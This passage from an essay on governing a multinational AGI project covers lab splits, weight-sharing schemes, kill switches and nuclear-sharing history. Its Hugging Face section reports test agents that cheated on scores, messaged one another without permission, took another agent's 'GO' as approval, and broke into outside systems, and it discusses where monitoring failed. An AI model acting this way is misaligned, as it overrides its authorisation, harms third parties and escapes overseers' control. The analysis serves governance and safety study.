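He also had a cheap place to go. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, gives much of the credit to Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. Lawrence had taken over an old naval air station at Livermore, California, for a giant particle accelerator that would make nuclear materials. The university would not support the project, so he persuaded Standard Oil to step in. The accelerator failed but left a site, and another Berkeley project had given a group of young physicists experience with bomb tests. Dean and Oppenheimer both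 later testified that the site and the physicists together helped change their minds.

Livermore opened in September 1952, nine months after the advisers' refusal, with 123 people and a budget of $600,000. Dean meant it to support Los Alamos. Teller threatened to quit unless it could design hydrogen bombs itself, and Dean agreed, partly to avoid antagonizing Teller's admirers at the Pentagon. Livermore's first designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954. By the time its designs began to succeed, it had more than a thousand staff.

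Teller could never act alone, since he needed the Air Force, the Pentagon and finally Dean, but he and his allies still secured a second weapons laboratory. His complaint that Los Alamos was neglecting the hydrogen bomb looks weaker in hindsight, because Los Alamos successfully tested the first one that same fall. A losing team can get its own laboratory even if its patron is wrong about the science.

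If nine governments ran an AGI project, a breakaway team would have nine possible patrons, some of which might have spare data centers. An idle data center would make a second project look like a modest expense, as the old air station did for Teller's second weapons lab.

### The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic

Dario Amodei led the teams at OpenAI that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, early versions of the models behind ChatGPT. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies for a *Wall Street Journal* history of the split, which To Vima republished. They report that the two sides fought over control, credit and strategy for years.

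The fight over control reached a crisis when Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, wanted to work on the new language models and Amodei refused to let him. Amodei's sister Daniela, who was co-leading the project, offered to step down rather than accept Brockman, and Altman reluctantly kept him off it. The Amodeis could block Brockman because the project depended on them.

Amodei and Altman also quarreled over credit, and Amodei told people that Altman underplayed his role. When Altman promoted Amodei in 2019, he told the board that Amodei would get as much publicity as the founders and had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". They were quarreling again a few months later.

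In 2017, Brockman suggested that OpenAI might sell AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, to avoid upsetting the balance between them. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China was close to treason, and considered quitting. An international project could easily face the same argument about which countries to admit.

Late in 2020, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. Weeks later he, Daniela and nearly a dozen others left OpenAI.

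Amodei has given more principled reasons for leaving OpenAI. He told Fortune (2023) that his group believed, more strongly than most at OpenAI, that models would keep improving with more computing power and that they needed work on alignment, meaning the values a model ends up with. In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*, he also says he lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, who themselves made the key decisions on governance and release. Both accounts may well be true. A project could rarely separate a team's safety concerns from its grievances, so the project's process for settling disputes would have to handle both.

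A quarrel among a few OpenAI executives created another laboratory, Anthropic, that decides for itself what to train and release, and the split proved hard to reverse. After firing Altman in 2023, OpenAI's board approached Amodei about merging the companies and taking Altman's job, but Palazzolo reports in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the idea did not get very far.

### Would a ban on outside development close the exit?

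If the countries in a single project had banned frontier training outside it, Amodei's group could not have founded Anthropic in any of them. The group might have given up, moved to a country outside the agreement, or stayed and kept arguing its case.

Teller's case suggests that many would keep fighting. He could not have started a private company to build hydrogen bombs, so he worked through the government. A ban may therefore turn resignations into lobbying campaigns. It would also weaken threats to resign, because the project's leaders would no longer fear creating a competitor. They could then more easily refuse a team's demands, whether the team was reckless or careful.

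Even so, a faction that stays inside the project is probably less dangerous than a new laboratory, because it remains subject to the safety authority and needs someone else to give it chips. This holds only if no member state can supply the faction with chips independently, so a state that backs the faction matters more if it has a data center.

The project could also give losing teams a better option than lobbying by letting them appeal to the safety authority, requiring a written answer, and setting a date for reconsidering the decision. It could reserve a small share of its chips for approaches that its leaders doubt, under the same safety rules as its other work. These measures would not have satisfied someone who wanted to run the whole program, as Teller and Amodei arguably did.

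### The attack on Hugging Face

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, were part of an OpenAI test of how well several of its models could hack. The test used a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to write to one another on an improvised message board. Over the following days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

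These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three researchers work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

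OpenAI had authorized each agent to attack one piece of software, in a closed environment, through one specified weakness. It had not authorized the agents to communicate, use the open internet or touch any other company's systems. But it had switched off or left out several protections that its customers' versions have, because it wanted to see what the models could do.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They worked out the expected answers within hours, but they had read that the scoring system would also check how they got them. Most of the agents that joined the attack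 were looking for clues about that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

OpenAI blames four tendencies: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with hopeless tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It thinks the communication grew out of training that taught agents to work together on shared tasks.

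The last tendency matters for how a project should define approval. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems outside the test, and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and carried on. The agents had developed customs for asking permission, including words for holding and vetoing an action, but the agents giving permission wanted the same result as those asking for it. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the work assignments during the periods when it was active, though no human had put it in charge.

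Some agents refused, including one that described the intrusion as "clearly unethical" and left. At least one took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. But of 533 agents that had already been on the board for several hours, more than 90% joined the attack, some perhaps only briefly.

The investigators' evidence has limits. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI set the period they could examine, which excluded similar behavior during training in May and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Their remit also excluded how training had produced the behavior, so that part of the explanation comes mostly from OpenAI. There were about 1,300 very long records, and the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, do much of the reading. They did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had.

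### Why 1,200 copies are not 1,200 independent actors

All copies of a model have the same weights, so they share its flaws. They can behave differently because they receive different instructions and their outputs are partly random. But if one copy would break a rule, many others probably would too.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of having a certain flaw, and that if it does, each copy has a 1% chance of doing something harmful in a given week. A single copy then has a 0.1% chance of doing harm that week. If 1,200 independent actors each had that chance, the probability that at least one did harm would be 69.9%. For 1,200 copies it is only 10%, because there is a 90% chance that none of them has the flaw. The effective count for these copies is therefore about 105 independent actors.

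In the remaining 10% of cases, the project should expect about twelve copies to do harm in the same week, and more if they can persuade one another. Refusals by the other copies would not prevent the harm, because one willing copy is enough to cause it.

Copies of one model also make poor approvers because, like board members who all rely on one report, they are likely to make the same mistakes. Requiring several agents to agree therefore adds little protection unless they run on different models or a human holds one of the votes. Counting each model, together with the conditions it runs under, as one possible decision point is more useful than counting its copies.

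### What a merger would change

A merged project could apply one set of safeguards to all its models. OpenAI had a system that monitored many of its agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run the system on these tests. The company estimates that the system in use by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A merger would make one body responsible for gaps in monitoring, but it would not guarantee full coverage, since OpenAI had such gaps as a single organization.

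A single project could also stop all its members' frontier models with one order. OpenAI shut down and locked away the research model after the attack. It now expects staff who receive a severe alert to halt the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Its competitors did not have to do the same, and OpenAI warns that many other models, including some that anyone can download, will soon have comparable abilities.

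But people must first notice that something is wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not understand that agents were communicating. Staff repaired the affected system, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board.

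OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack by someone it had not identified. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen login credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face, an outside company with its own staff and systems, had contained the attack first.

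Such companies would still exist after a merger, but the AI tools they used for defense might all run on the project's models. Investigators might also depend on those models. METR and Redwood could in principle have used another laboratory's model to check GPT-5.6 Sol's interpretation of the records. With only one developer, they would have had no comparable model for that check.

A merger would thus make some kinds of failure rarer but larger. If five laboratories each had an independent 10% chance of building a flawed model, there would be a 41% chance that at least one did and a one in 100,000 chance that all five did. With one model for everyone, both chances would be 10%. Real laboratories' failures are less independent, as the break-ins by four companies' models in 2026 suggest.

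The project could recover part of the benefit by keeping a second team that trains a separate model and uses it to watch the first. The record of the US nuclear weapons laboratories is somewhat encouraging. Sybil Francis's doctoral thesis, *Warhead politics*, finds that Los Alamos and Livermore approached bomb design differently despite having essentially the same mission. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) reports that the two routinely competed on designs, and that they reviewed each other's work more closely after the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992.

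The reviewers could be wrong. Livermore scientists mistakenly judged a Los Alamos warhead, the W88, unsafe and advised against building it, according to Washington Monthly. Such a mistake does less harm when reviewers can only advise than when they have a veto.

A second model would use a lot of computing time and could start a new race inside the project. It would also have to differ enough from the first to be useful. Developers often train one model on text that another has written, which could pass on the same flaw, so the two teams would need separate training data as well as separate staff. The second team would also need a way to contact the safety authority directly, so that a warning like the one in May would reach people who could act on it.

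## How member states could hold a shared model

A rival team or a head of government can do far more alone if they have a full copy of the model and enough computers to run it. In a project run by several governments, who has both depends on how the members share the model. The project could give every member a full copy, encrypt the weights and split the power to decrypt them among the members, or spread its computers across their territories. William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" combines the last two.

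| Design | What one member could do alone | What one member could block | What must be true technically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy for every member | Run, retrain or publish the model | Nothing outside its own territory | Every member can keep out thieves |
| Encrypted weights, split among members | Nothing with its own share | Nothing, unless the rule requires every member's agreement | The computers that run the model hide the weights from whoever controls them |
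| Computers spread over members' territory | Seize the machines it hosts and any full model on them | The computing that it hosts | Sites in different countries can run one model together, if no site is to have all of it |

### A full copy for every member

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies in which the project would transfer the weights to licensed organizations in each participating country. The partnership is partly modeled on the F-35 fighter program, whose partner countries share the costs and receive technology in three tiers. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a project for mid-sized AI powers, without the United States or China. The founders would choose whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish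 them. Licensing could mean handing over the weights or only selling access to a model that runs elsewhere, which would give members far less control over it.

No other member could stop a government from running, retraining or publishing its copy. If nine members each misjudged a harmful act 15.9% of the time, as in the earlier example, at least one would go ahead 78.9% of the time. Each copy would also pass to the member's next government, whatever its politics. The project could withhold later models from a member that broke the rules, but that threat would weaken once the member's copy was good enough to do AI research.

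If each member held a copy of the weights, no member could cut off the others or be the only one with the model. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that if one country led, others might force it to share the weights by threatening war or withholding essential chipmaking parts. Handing out copies at the start would remove the reason for such pressure. But a thief would need to get past only the weakest of nine security systems, and the staff of each could leak the weights.

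### Splitting a key among several holders

Secret sharing splits a secret among several holders so that no small group of them can recover it. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill suggests using Adi Shamir's method or something similar.

A secret number, say 7, can be split among three holders so that any two can recover it. Each holder gets one point on a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x. The points could be (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. A holder with one point learns nothing about the number, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height.

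For a rule of six out of nine, the project would replace the line with a curve that takes six points to determine (a polynomial of degree five) and hand out nine points. Five governments could pool their points and still learn nothing about the secret. This is exactly true because real systems do the arithmetic with remainders, as on a clock face.

The weights of a large model fill an enormous file, so the simplest approach is to encrypt them and split the key, a number short enough to print on a card, into shares. If nine governments each held a share and any six shares could open the file, three governments could lose theirs without locking out the rest. If all nine shares were necessary, one government could make the model permanently unusable by destroying its own, unless somebody had kept a backup.

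### Why somebody has to decrypt the weights

To produce each word or piece of a word, a computer does billions of multiplications with the model's weights, and ordinary chips can do this only if the weights are unencrypted. Once six governments approve, the whole model therefore sits unencrypted in the memory of the computers that run it, and whoever controls those computers may be able to copy it. A model that serves customers around the clock stays decrypted the whole time. The weights are also unencrypted during ordinary training.

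A split key therefore protects a model in storage but not one in use. Researchers have tried several ways around this.

In secure multiparty computation, each party does arithmetic on its own share of the model, and the parties combine only the results. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, considered this as a way to require every party's consent each time anybody used a model, but found it too slow for training large networks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) estimates that even the best methods of running encrypted models slow them about a hundredfold. One system cited in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) took about five minutes per token on a model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take almost 42 hours.

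Martic and colleagues proposed splitting a model by giving one party the first layer and another party the rest. The two would pass intermediate results back and forth, so neither could run the model alone, and this would add little computation. But a party could try to retrain the part it lacked. To see how hard this was, the researchers erased parts of trained image-recognition and game-playing networks and measured how much retraining it took to restore their performance, as a fraction of the original training. The amount depended much more on the type and position of the missing part than on how many weights it had, so a government could hold a large share of the weights and still have little power to stop the others from using the model. The researchers also warn that much faster ways to restore a model probably exist.

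*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a treaty arrangement in which a country does most of a model's computing itself, but an internationally monitored data center does a small, essential part, such as one layer. The center could stop the model by refusing to do its part, as long as the country could not rebuild the missing part.

Another danger is that one participant collects the pieces over time. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), holders of neighboring pieces regularly apply a random change and its exact opposite. The changes cancel out, so the model works as before, but pieces from different times no longer fit together. On models with up to about a billion weights, doing this every 30 seconds slowed the output by 3%. Making mismatched pieces work together took at least 60% as much training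 text as training a model from scratch.

This method assumes that an attacker controls only a small share of the computers, which would be false for a country that hosted half of them. Suppose a project divides its model into ten pieces, keeps eight copies of each, and assigns the copies to computers at random. A country with half the computers would have at least one copy of every piece about 96% of the time, and could take them all at once.

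The project could encrypt the weights so that only particular chips could decrypt them, inside a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed area of the chip whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) concludes that such environments are currently the only practical way to protect a running model, and benchmarks cited in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* show a slowdown below 7%.

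The approach is most vulnerable to physical attack. A host government would have the chips in its own territory, skilled engineers, and as much time as it wanted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the approach as unlikely to survive such attacks without much tougher chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's version. Citing an earlier analysis, it also reports that the version for AI chips did not yet cover jobs spread over many chips, such as frontier training.

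The protection also relies on keys built into each chip during manufacture. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so the other members would have to trust that the US government could not force a company to help it bypass the protection.

A member government could not add these protections later on its own. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) reviewed 50 defenses for AI services and found that customers cannot adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider without the provider's cooperation. Governments that wanted them would need to insist on them before the project built its data centers.

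### Spreading the computers

If every site runs the whole model, each host government has nearly everything that a full copy would give it, but it would have to seize the machines openly instead of using a copy it lawfully owned. Whether this restrains governments is partly a historical question, and the closest comparison is nuclear weapons stored on allied territory. A host could also switch off its own machines, but the other sites would keep running the model.

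If each site held only some of the model's layers, no host could run the model alone. But any host could shut it down for everyone, unless other countries kept spare copies of its layers. Those copies would give the hosts that kept them a larger part of the model, making it easier to seize.

Training a model across borders is harder than running one that way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights on computers in different continents over ordinary internet connections. Abecassis and colleagues expect computers concentrated in one place to keep some advantage. They propose pooling computing across borders but having fewer core facilities than members, partly to bring enough talented people together. Some members might then host nothing important, and so be unable to seize the model or interrupt it.

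### The keys and switches of Intelsat for AGI

In MacAskill's plan, the United States and eight allies would found the project. Half of its computers would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. In the version Forethought explains most fully, each founder would receive part of the encrypted weights, "if technically feasible", and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anybody could decrypt the weights. The leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill switches for the data centers. MacAskill has since become more hesitant about any international AGI project, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment.

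The threshold formula from the earlier section shows how differently the keys and the kill switches would work. The table uses the same error rates and assumes each founder judges independently. For the kill switches, a harmful act is an unnecessary shutdown and a good act is a justified one.

| Founders who must agree, out of nine | Harmful act goes ahead | Good act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.9% | over 99.99% |
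| 2 | 43.0% | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 16.0% | 99.99% |
| 6 | 0.09% | 95.9% |

Six of the nine founders would wrongly agree to decrypt the weights about 0.09% of the time. That figure is probably too low, because the founders might sometimes all rely on the same American intelligence. If they did so one time in five, the figure would rise to 3.2%.

More importantly, the calculation applies only while the weights are locked. Once the founders had approved a deployment, the United States could have a running copy in its half of the data centers. If it could extract the weights and had a 15.9% chance of wrongly doing so, the total risk would be about 16%, however carefully the nine had voted. The six-of-nine rule adds about 0.005 to the effective count, while the United States, as host, adds 1.

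Unnecessary shutdowns would be much more common than wrongful decryptions. If each founder can trigger a shutdown alone, which MacAskill's wording suggests but does not settle, at least one would shut down the project unnecessarily about 79% of the time. An unnecessary shutdown matters less than a wrongful decryption, because a shutdown is reversible.

Requiring three founders to agree would cut unnecessary shutdowns to 16% and almost never prevent a justified one. But this assumes the founders are honestly trying to judge what is best. If the United States were taking over the data centers, three of the other eight would have to act against the country that protects most of them militarily, and that dependence might make them all hesitate. Letting one founder act alone is more valuable in that case than in the cases the table covers.

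The plan also lacks a rule for restarting. If the host could restart the computers by itself, a shutdown would achieve little. If all nine founders had to agree, any one of them could keep the project closed indefinitely. A temporary suspension followed by a vote, like the one described earlier for an AI safety board, would avoid both problems.

A switch must also work when the host opposes its use. If a shutdown depended on a signal from abroad, the host could prevent it by cutting the cable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design in which thousands of small security circuits on each chip would need a new cryptographic license at regular intervals. The chip would stop working when its license ran out, so cutting the cable would cause a shutdown. Such off-switches still need research, and new chips take years to design, manufacture and install.

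Chips could also be made to start a training run only after every party has signed for it, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares to "distributing a veto". Nobody has built a prototype, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and one open question is what should happen when a government doesn't respond to a request to sign.

MacAskill suspects that the United States would refuse to give other countries kill switches. Forethought therefore includes a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and may destroy its own if it thinks others have broken the agreement. A founder that was wrong about this would destroy only its own share. But if the United States owned the half of the chips on its territory, the other eight founders could destroy all of theirs and the United States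 would still have a working data center. Destroying chips is also much harder to reverse than switching them off.

The keys would also constrain the United States in a way it might not accept. Each founder's share counts equally, so six other founders could decrypt the model without American consent if they had the complete encrypted file and enough computers. The project could prevent this by requiring the American share for every decryption, which would give the United States a veto.

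### What the votes would allow

Under the plan, each country's votes would depend on how much of the project it owns. The United States would own 52%, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. The plan reserves 10% for countries in good standing, meaning those that have kept the rules on frontier training. It offers the remaining 23% for sale in stages to other members, including companies, though only countries could vote.

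With 52% of the votes, the United States could make any ordinary decision alone and block any major one, since major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. Under the draft treaty, major decisions include when to deploy a model or release its weights, what limits to put on the AI's values, and how to enforce the agreement. The United States could therefore block any enforcement against itself.

Starting a training run is not on the list. The project's safety policy would need a two-thirds vote, but if that policy did not forbid a particular run, the United States could apparently order it alone. It is also unclear whether using a new model inside the project, for example to do AI research, would count as deployment.

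In the main text of the plan, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would need at least five others to agree, and any four founders could block the decision, even though four of the smaller ones might own only a few percent. The draft treaty at the end of the same document leaves out this condition, the split keys and the kill switches.

Without the founders' condition, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points of the votes. The other eight founders together would have barely enough to supply them. But the United States could instead get them from countries that had bought shares or received them for good standing, and so release the weights over the objections of all eight.

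The United States might be able to reach two-thirds of the vote alone, which is enough under the draft treaty to release the weights or amend the treaty itself. Companies have no votes, so if they bought the whole 23% on sale and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or about 67.5%. If unsold shares didn't count either, it would have the same 67.5% on the first day, before any shares were sold.

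The drafters could close this gap by counting votes as a percentage of all shares. Under that rule, if companies owned 23% of the shares, the United States would still need 14.7 more percentage points, and countries with just over 10% could block it. Putting the founders' condition into the treaty would also close the gap, and would protect the smaller founders better.

### What happened to America's share of Intelsat

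The original Intelsat had a similar arrangement. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% from other members. For some of these, such as budgets and contracts, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

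Intelsat's permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40%. The United States had promised in advance to negotiate these agreements, expecting to lose influence, in return for a quick start on good terms.

MacAskill's plan also calls for permanent arrangements later, but the United States might be much less willing to give up power after AGI than it was with satellites. Forethought argues that if AI progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become something close to a world government. It still recommends a temporary agreement, because people would be better able to design a permanent one after more thought and with AI's help. It also favors fixed voting shares, so that no country could gain votes by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Fixed shares would not stop a country from refusing to renegotiate, and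 the other founders' bargaining power would depend heavily on whether their keys and switches still worked.

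## What NATO nuclear sharing shows about seizure by a host state

A government that hosts part of a shared AI project could send soldiers to seize the data center. Nobody has tried this, because no such project exists, but several countries have hosted American nuclear weapons for more than sixty years while the United States tried to keep control of their use. In that time, coups overthrew some of the host governments, and two of the hosts nearly went to war with each other.

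### How nuclear sharing works

Under nuclear sharing, the United States stores nuclear bombs at its NATO allies' air bases. According to Defence Blog's *Pentagon maintains a stockpile of nearly 150 nuclear bombs at European bases*, American airmen guard the bombs in peacetime, and only the US president can authorize their use. In a war, most host countries would use their own pilots and aircraft to drop some of the bombs.

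The Federation of American Scientists estimates that 100 to 120 of these bombs, called B61s, are at six or seven bases in 2026. The hosts are Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey and possibly the United Kingdom. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons on the Territories of 5 NATO States* lists about 100 bombs at six sites and does not include the United Kingdom.

Turkey is a special case because a government that seized the bombs there might have no plane ready to drop them. Woolf (2016), in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey*, an analysis for Congress, wrote that Turkey kept no aircraft able to carry the bombs and did not let the United States station its own nuclear aircraft at Incirlik, the base where they are stored. Other NATO planes would have to fly in to collect them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative still lists Turkish F-16s among the delivery aircraft, but Kristensen,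 Korda and colleagues (2025) count Turkey as a host that does not operate nuclear forces.

### What inspectors found in 1960

In November and December 1960, five members of Congress toured more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. In a letter to President Kennedy the following February, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) called the system of American custody "fictional" and warned of accidental detonations and unauthorized use.

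Part of the problem was that some weapons were already attached to allied aircraft and missiles for quick launch. *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), a survey of allied bases, found allied personnel so closely involved with these weapons that they helped enforce the two-person rule on the Americans. Allied personnel who wanted to seize a bomb might therefore already have been working near one.

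Turkey worried the committee most, because its army had overthrown the government in May 1960. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the committee's staff told the State Department that the leaders of a coup might seize a poorly protected weapon and use it to threaten their rivals. The committee's staff also claimed that General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander, had twice almost ordered all the weapons out of Turkey. Norstad denied it and said his own staff had only done a routine review of its evacuation plans.

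In 1959, when Washington was considering putting Jupiter missiles in Turkey, State Department planner Henry Owen warned that they would be a standing commitment that the United States could not easily withdraw if an irresponsible Turkish government came to power. The United States deployed them anyway, partly because Turkey opposed cancelling the plan.

### The order to fit locks

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted electronic locks on US nuclear weapons in Europe. It asked two weapons scientists, Harold Agnew and John Foster, to study the idea in 1960, according to the record of the committee's session with General Lyman Lemnitzer. President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to NATO allies until there were plans for such locks, the National Security Archive reports. On 6 June 1962 he ordered them for every nuclear weapon in NATO's European commands, including those assigned to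 American forces.

President Kennedy's order, published as *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (The White House, 1962), came with a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. The locks, later called permissive action links, would be of two kinds. Larger weapons would get an electromechanical lock that kept them from working until it received a preset number. On some bombs that were hard to modify, a combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug, and the plugs would be kept in safes that could destroy their contents.

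Wiesner listed four aims for a lock, from the easiest to the hardest:

- It could stop a deranged individual.
- It could satisfy the legal and political requirement of American control.
- It could keep American or allied troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis or a battle.
- It could make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it by force.

He thought the available equipment would probably be decisive against the deranged individual and would deter the troops. But he told Kennedy that the last aim "cannot be fully achieved" until engineers had developed weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tampered with the lock. That aim covered seizure by a host government, so the designers knew from the beginning that the locks were weakest against the host.

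Wiesner also pointed out that the lock's strictness depended on the rules about who held the number. Any level of command could hold it, including the American officer guarding the weapon. If necessary, headquarters could send that officer the number, restoring the old state of readiness. That would most likely happen in a crisis, when seizure is also most likely.

Kennedy could have locked only the Jupiter missiles and the weapons on allied alert aircraft. The National Security Archive's history, which OpEdNews reposted, suggests that officials may have rejected this as unfair to the allies. In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* gave the lock program the government's top priority.

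### Greece and Turkey in 1974

In July 1974, officers loyal to Greece's military government overthrew the president of Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island five days later. Greece and Turkey, both NATO allies with American nuclear weapons on their territory, were close to war.

*The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, an official Department of Defense history, describes an order that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger gave when Turkish troops landed in Cyprus. The order covered aircraft in Greece and Turkey and surface-to-air missiles in Greece. Censors have blacked out what American commanders were to do, but most likely they were to remove nuclear weapons from the planes and missiles. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told his British counterpart that month that the nuclear weapons in both countries "had been secured". Schlesinger then received reports that the Turks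 were not cooperating fully.

Greece did seize American military cargo during the crisis. It stopped an American merchant ship towing ten barges of munitions, three of them meant for Turkey, and unloaded them all. Schlesinger halted military aid to both countries, but Kissinger was furious and insisted on unannounced "technical delays" instead, because he feared a formal cutoff would be politically hard to reverse. An owner may threaten to punish an ally for seizing something but may not want to follow through once it happens. The same would apply to an AI project that relied on the threat of withholding future models from members that broke the rules.

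The Greek government that started the crisis fell within ten days. Vetting a host state when it joins does little to establish who will govern it during a later crisis.

In 1975, after Congress stopped military aid to Turkey, Turkey closed American installations but kept two air bases open, including Incirlik. In August, President Ford met Schlesinger and General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Brown mentioned that "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", apparently meaning the weapons storage sites. He said the American officer in charge had discretion to start shooting if he could not reach anyone outside. Brown wanted to change those instructions, except for an obvious raid. Schlesinger suggested telling the Turkish government that there had been some mistake and then taking the weapons out. Turkey made no move against the weapons, and the plan was not needed.

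The officer's instructions show how custody of weapons on foreign soil can let one person act unilaterally. With his communications cut, he could have started a battle between two allies. Guards at a project's data center abroad would need orders for the same situation.

### Incirlik in 2016

On 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government. Woolf cites unofficial reports that about 50 American nuclear bombs were at Incirlik air base. According to Consortium News' *Turkey's Nukes*, a tanker from Incirlik refueled the mutineers' fighter jets, which threatened the capital and Istanbul. After the coup failed, the government arrested several senior officers from the base and cut off the base's electricity for nearly a week.

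The bombs were in underground vaults inside aircraft shelters, and American guards, double fencing and sensors protected them. Nobody appears to have tried to take them. Woolf reports that most experts thought the bombs generally secure, although the vaults and locks were designed only to delay an intruder until security forces arrived.

Experts disagreed about how long the locks would delay a thief. Eric Schlosser, who wrote a book about nuclear accidents, thought someone with the right tools and training could open a vault and bypass the lock in a few hours. Robert Peurifoy, who helped design early versions of the locks, told reporters that they might only delay terrorists (The Japan Times, 2016). Rofer, drawing on 35 years at the Los Alamos laboratory, thought thieves might need weeks or months and would be pursued the whole time (*Are Nuclear Weapons Stored in Turkey Under Threat?*, 2016).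 The details of the locks are secret, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

Rofer was writing about plotters stealing a bomb. She said she could not fully address the possibility that the Turkish government itself would overrun the storage area. A government would have its own engineers and would be much harder to pursue on its own territory.

By then, withdrawing the weapons had also become harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Urgent*, a later appeal to return the bombs to the United States, argued that the country had waited so long that it had to choose between nuclear security and seeming to abandon Turkey. Owen had expected something similar in 1959.

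### A French bomb test during a coup

In April 1961, French scientists were preparing an atomic test in the Algerian desert, with a device that probably had no coded lock. On 22 April, four generals who opposed Algerian independence took over Algiers, and the rebels announced on the radio that the army had seized control of Algeria and the Sahara. The revolt lasted four days (Vaïsse 2021, *The Algiers Putsch*).

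The French fired the device on 25 April, as the revolt was collapsing. The blog Cockpit DZ quotes the physicist Yves Rocard, who said they ignored the weather and the quality of the measurements "to rid the site of any atomic bomb". This is one participant's recollection, reported second-hand. RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) leaves open whether Paris moved the test forward, but says the rebels might conceivably have ended up with a nuclear device.

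The rebels would have gained a test device on a tower, which they could not easily have dropped on anyone, but even the threat of it might have been useful to them. If Rocard is right, France kept the device from them by detonating it. The government could do this because it still had loyal people at the site and because the device was built for a test.

### Ukraine's inheritance

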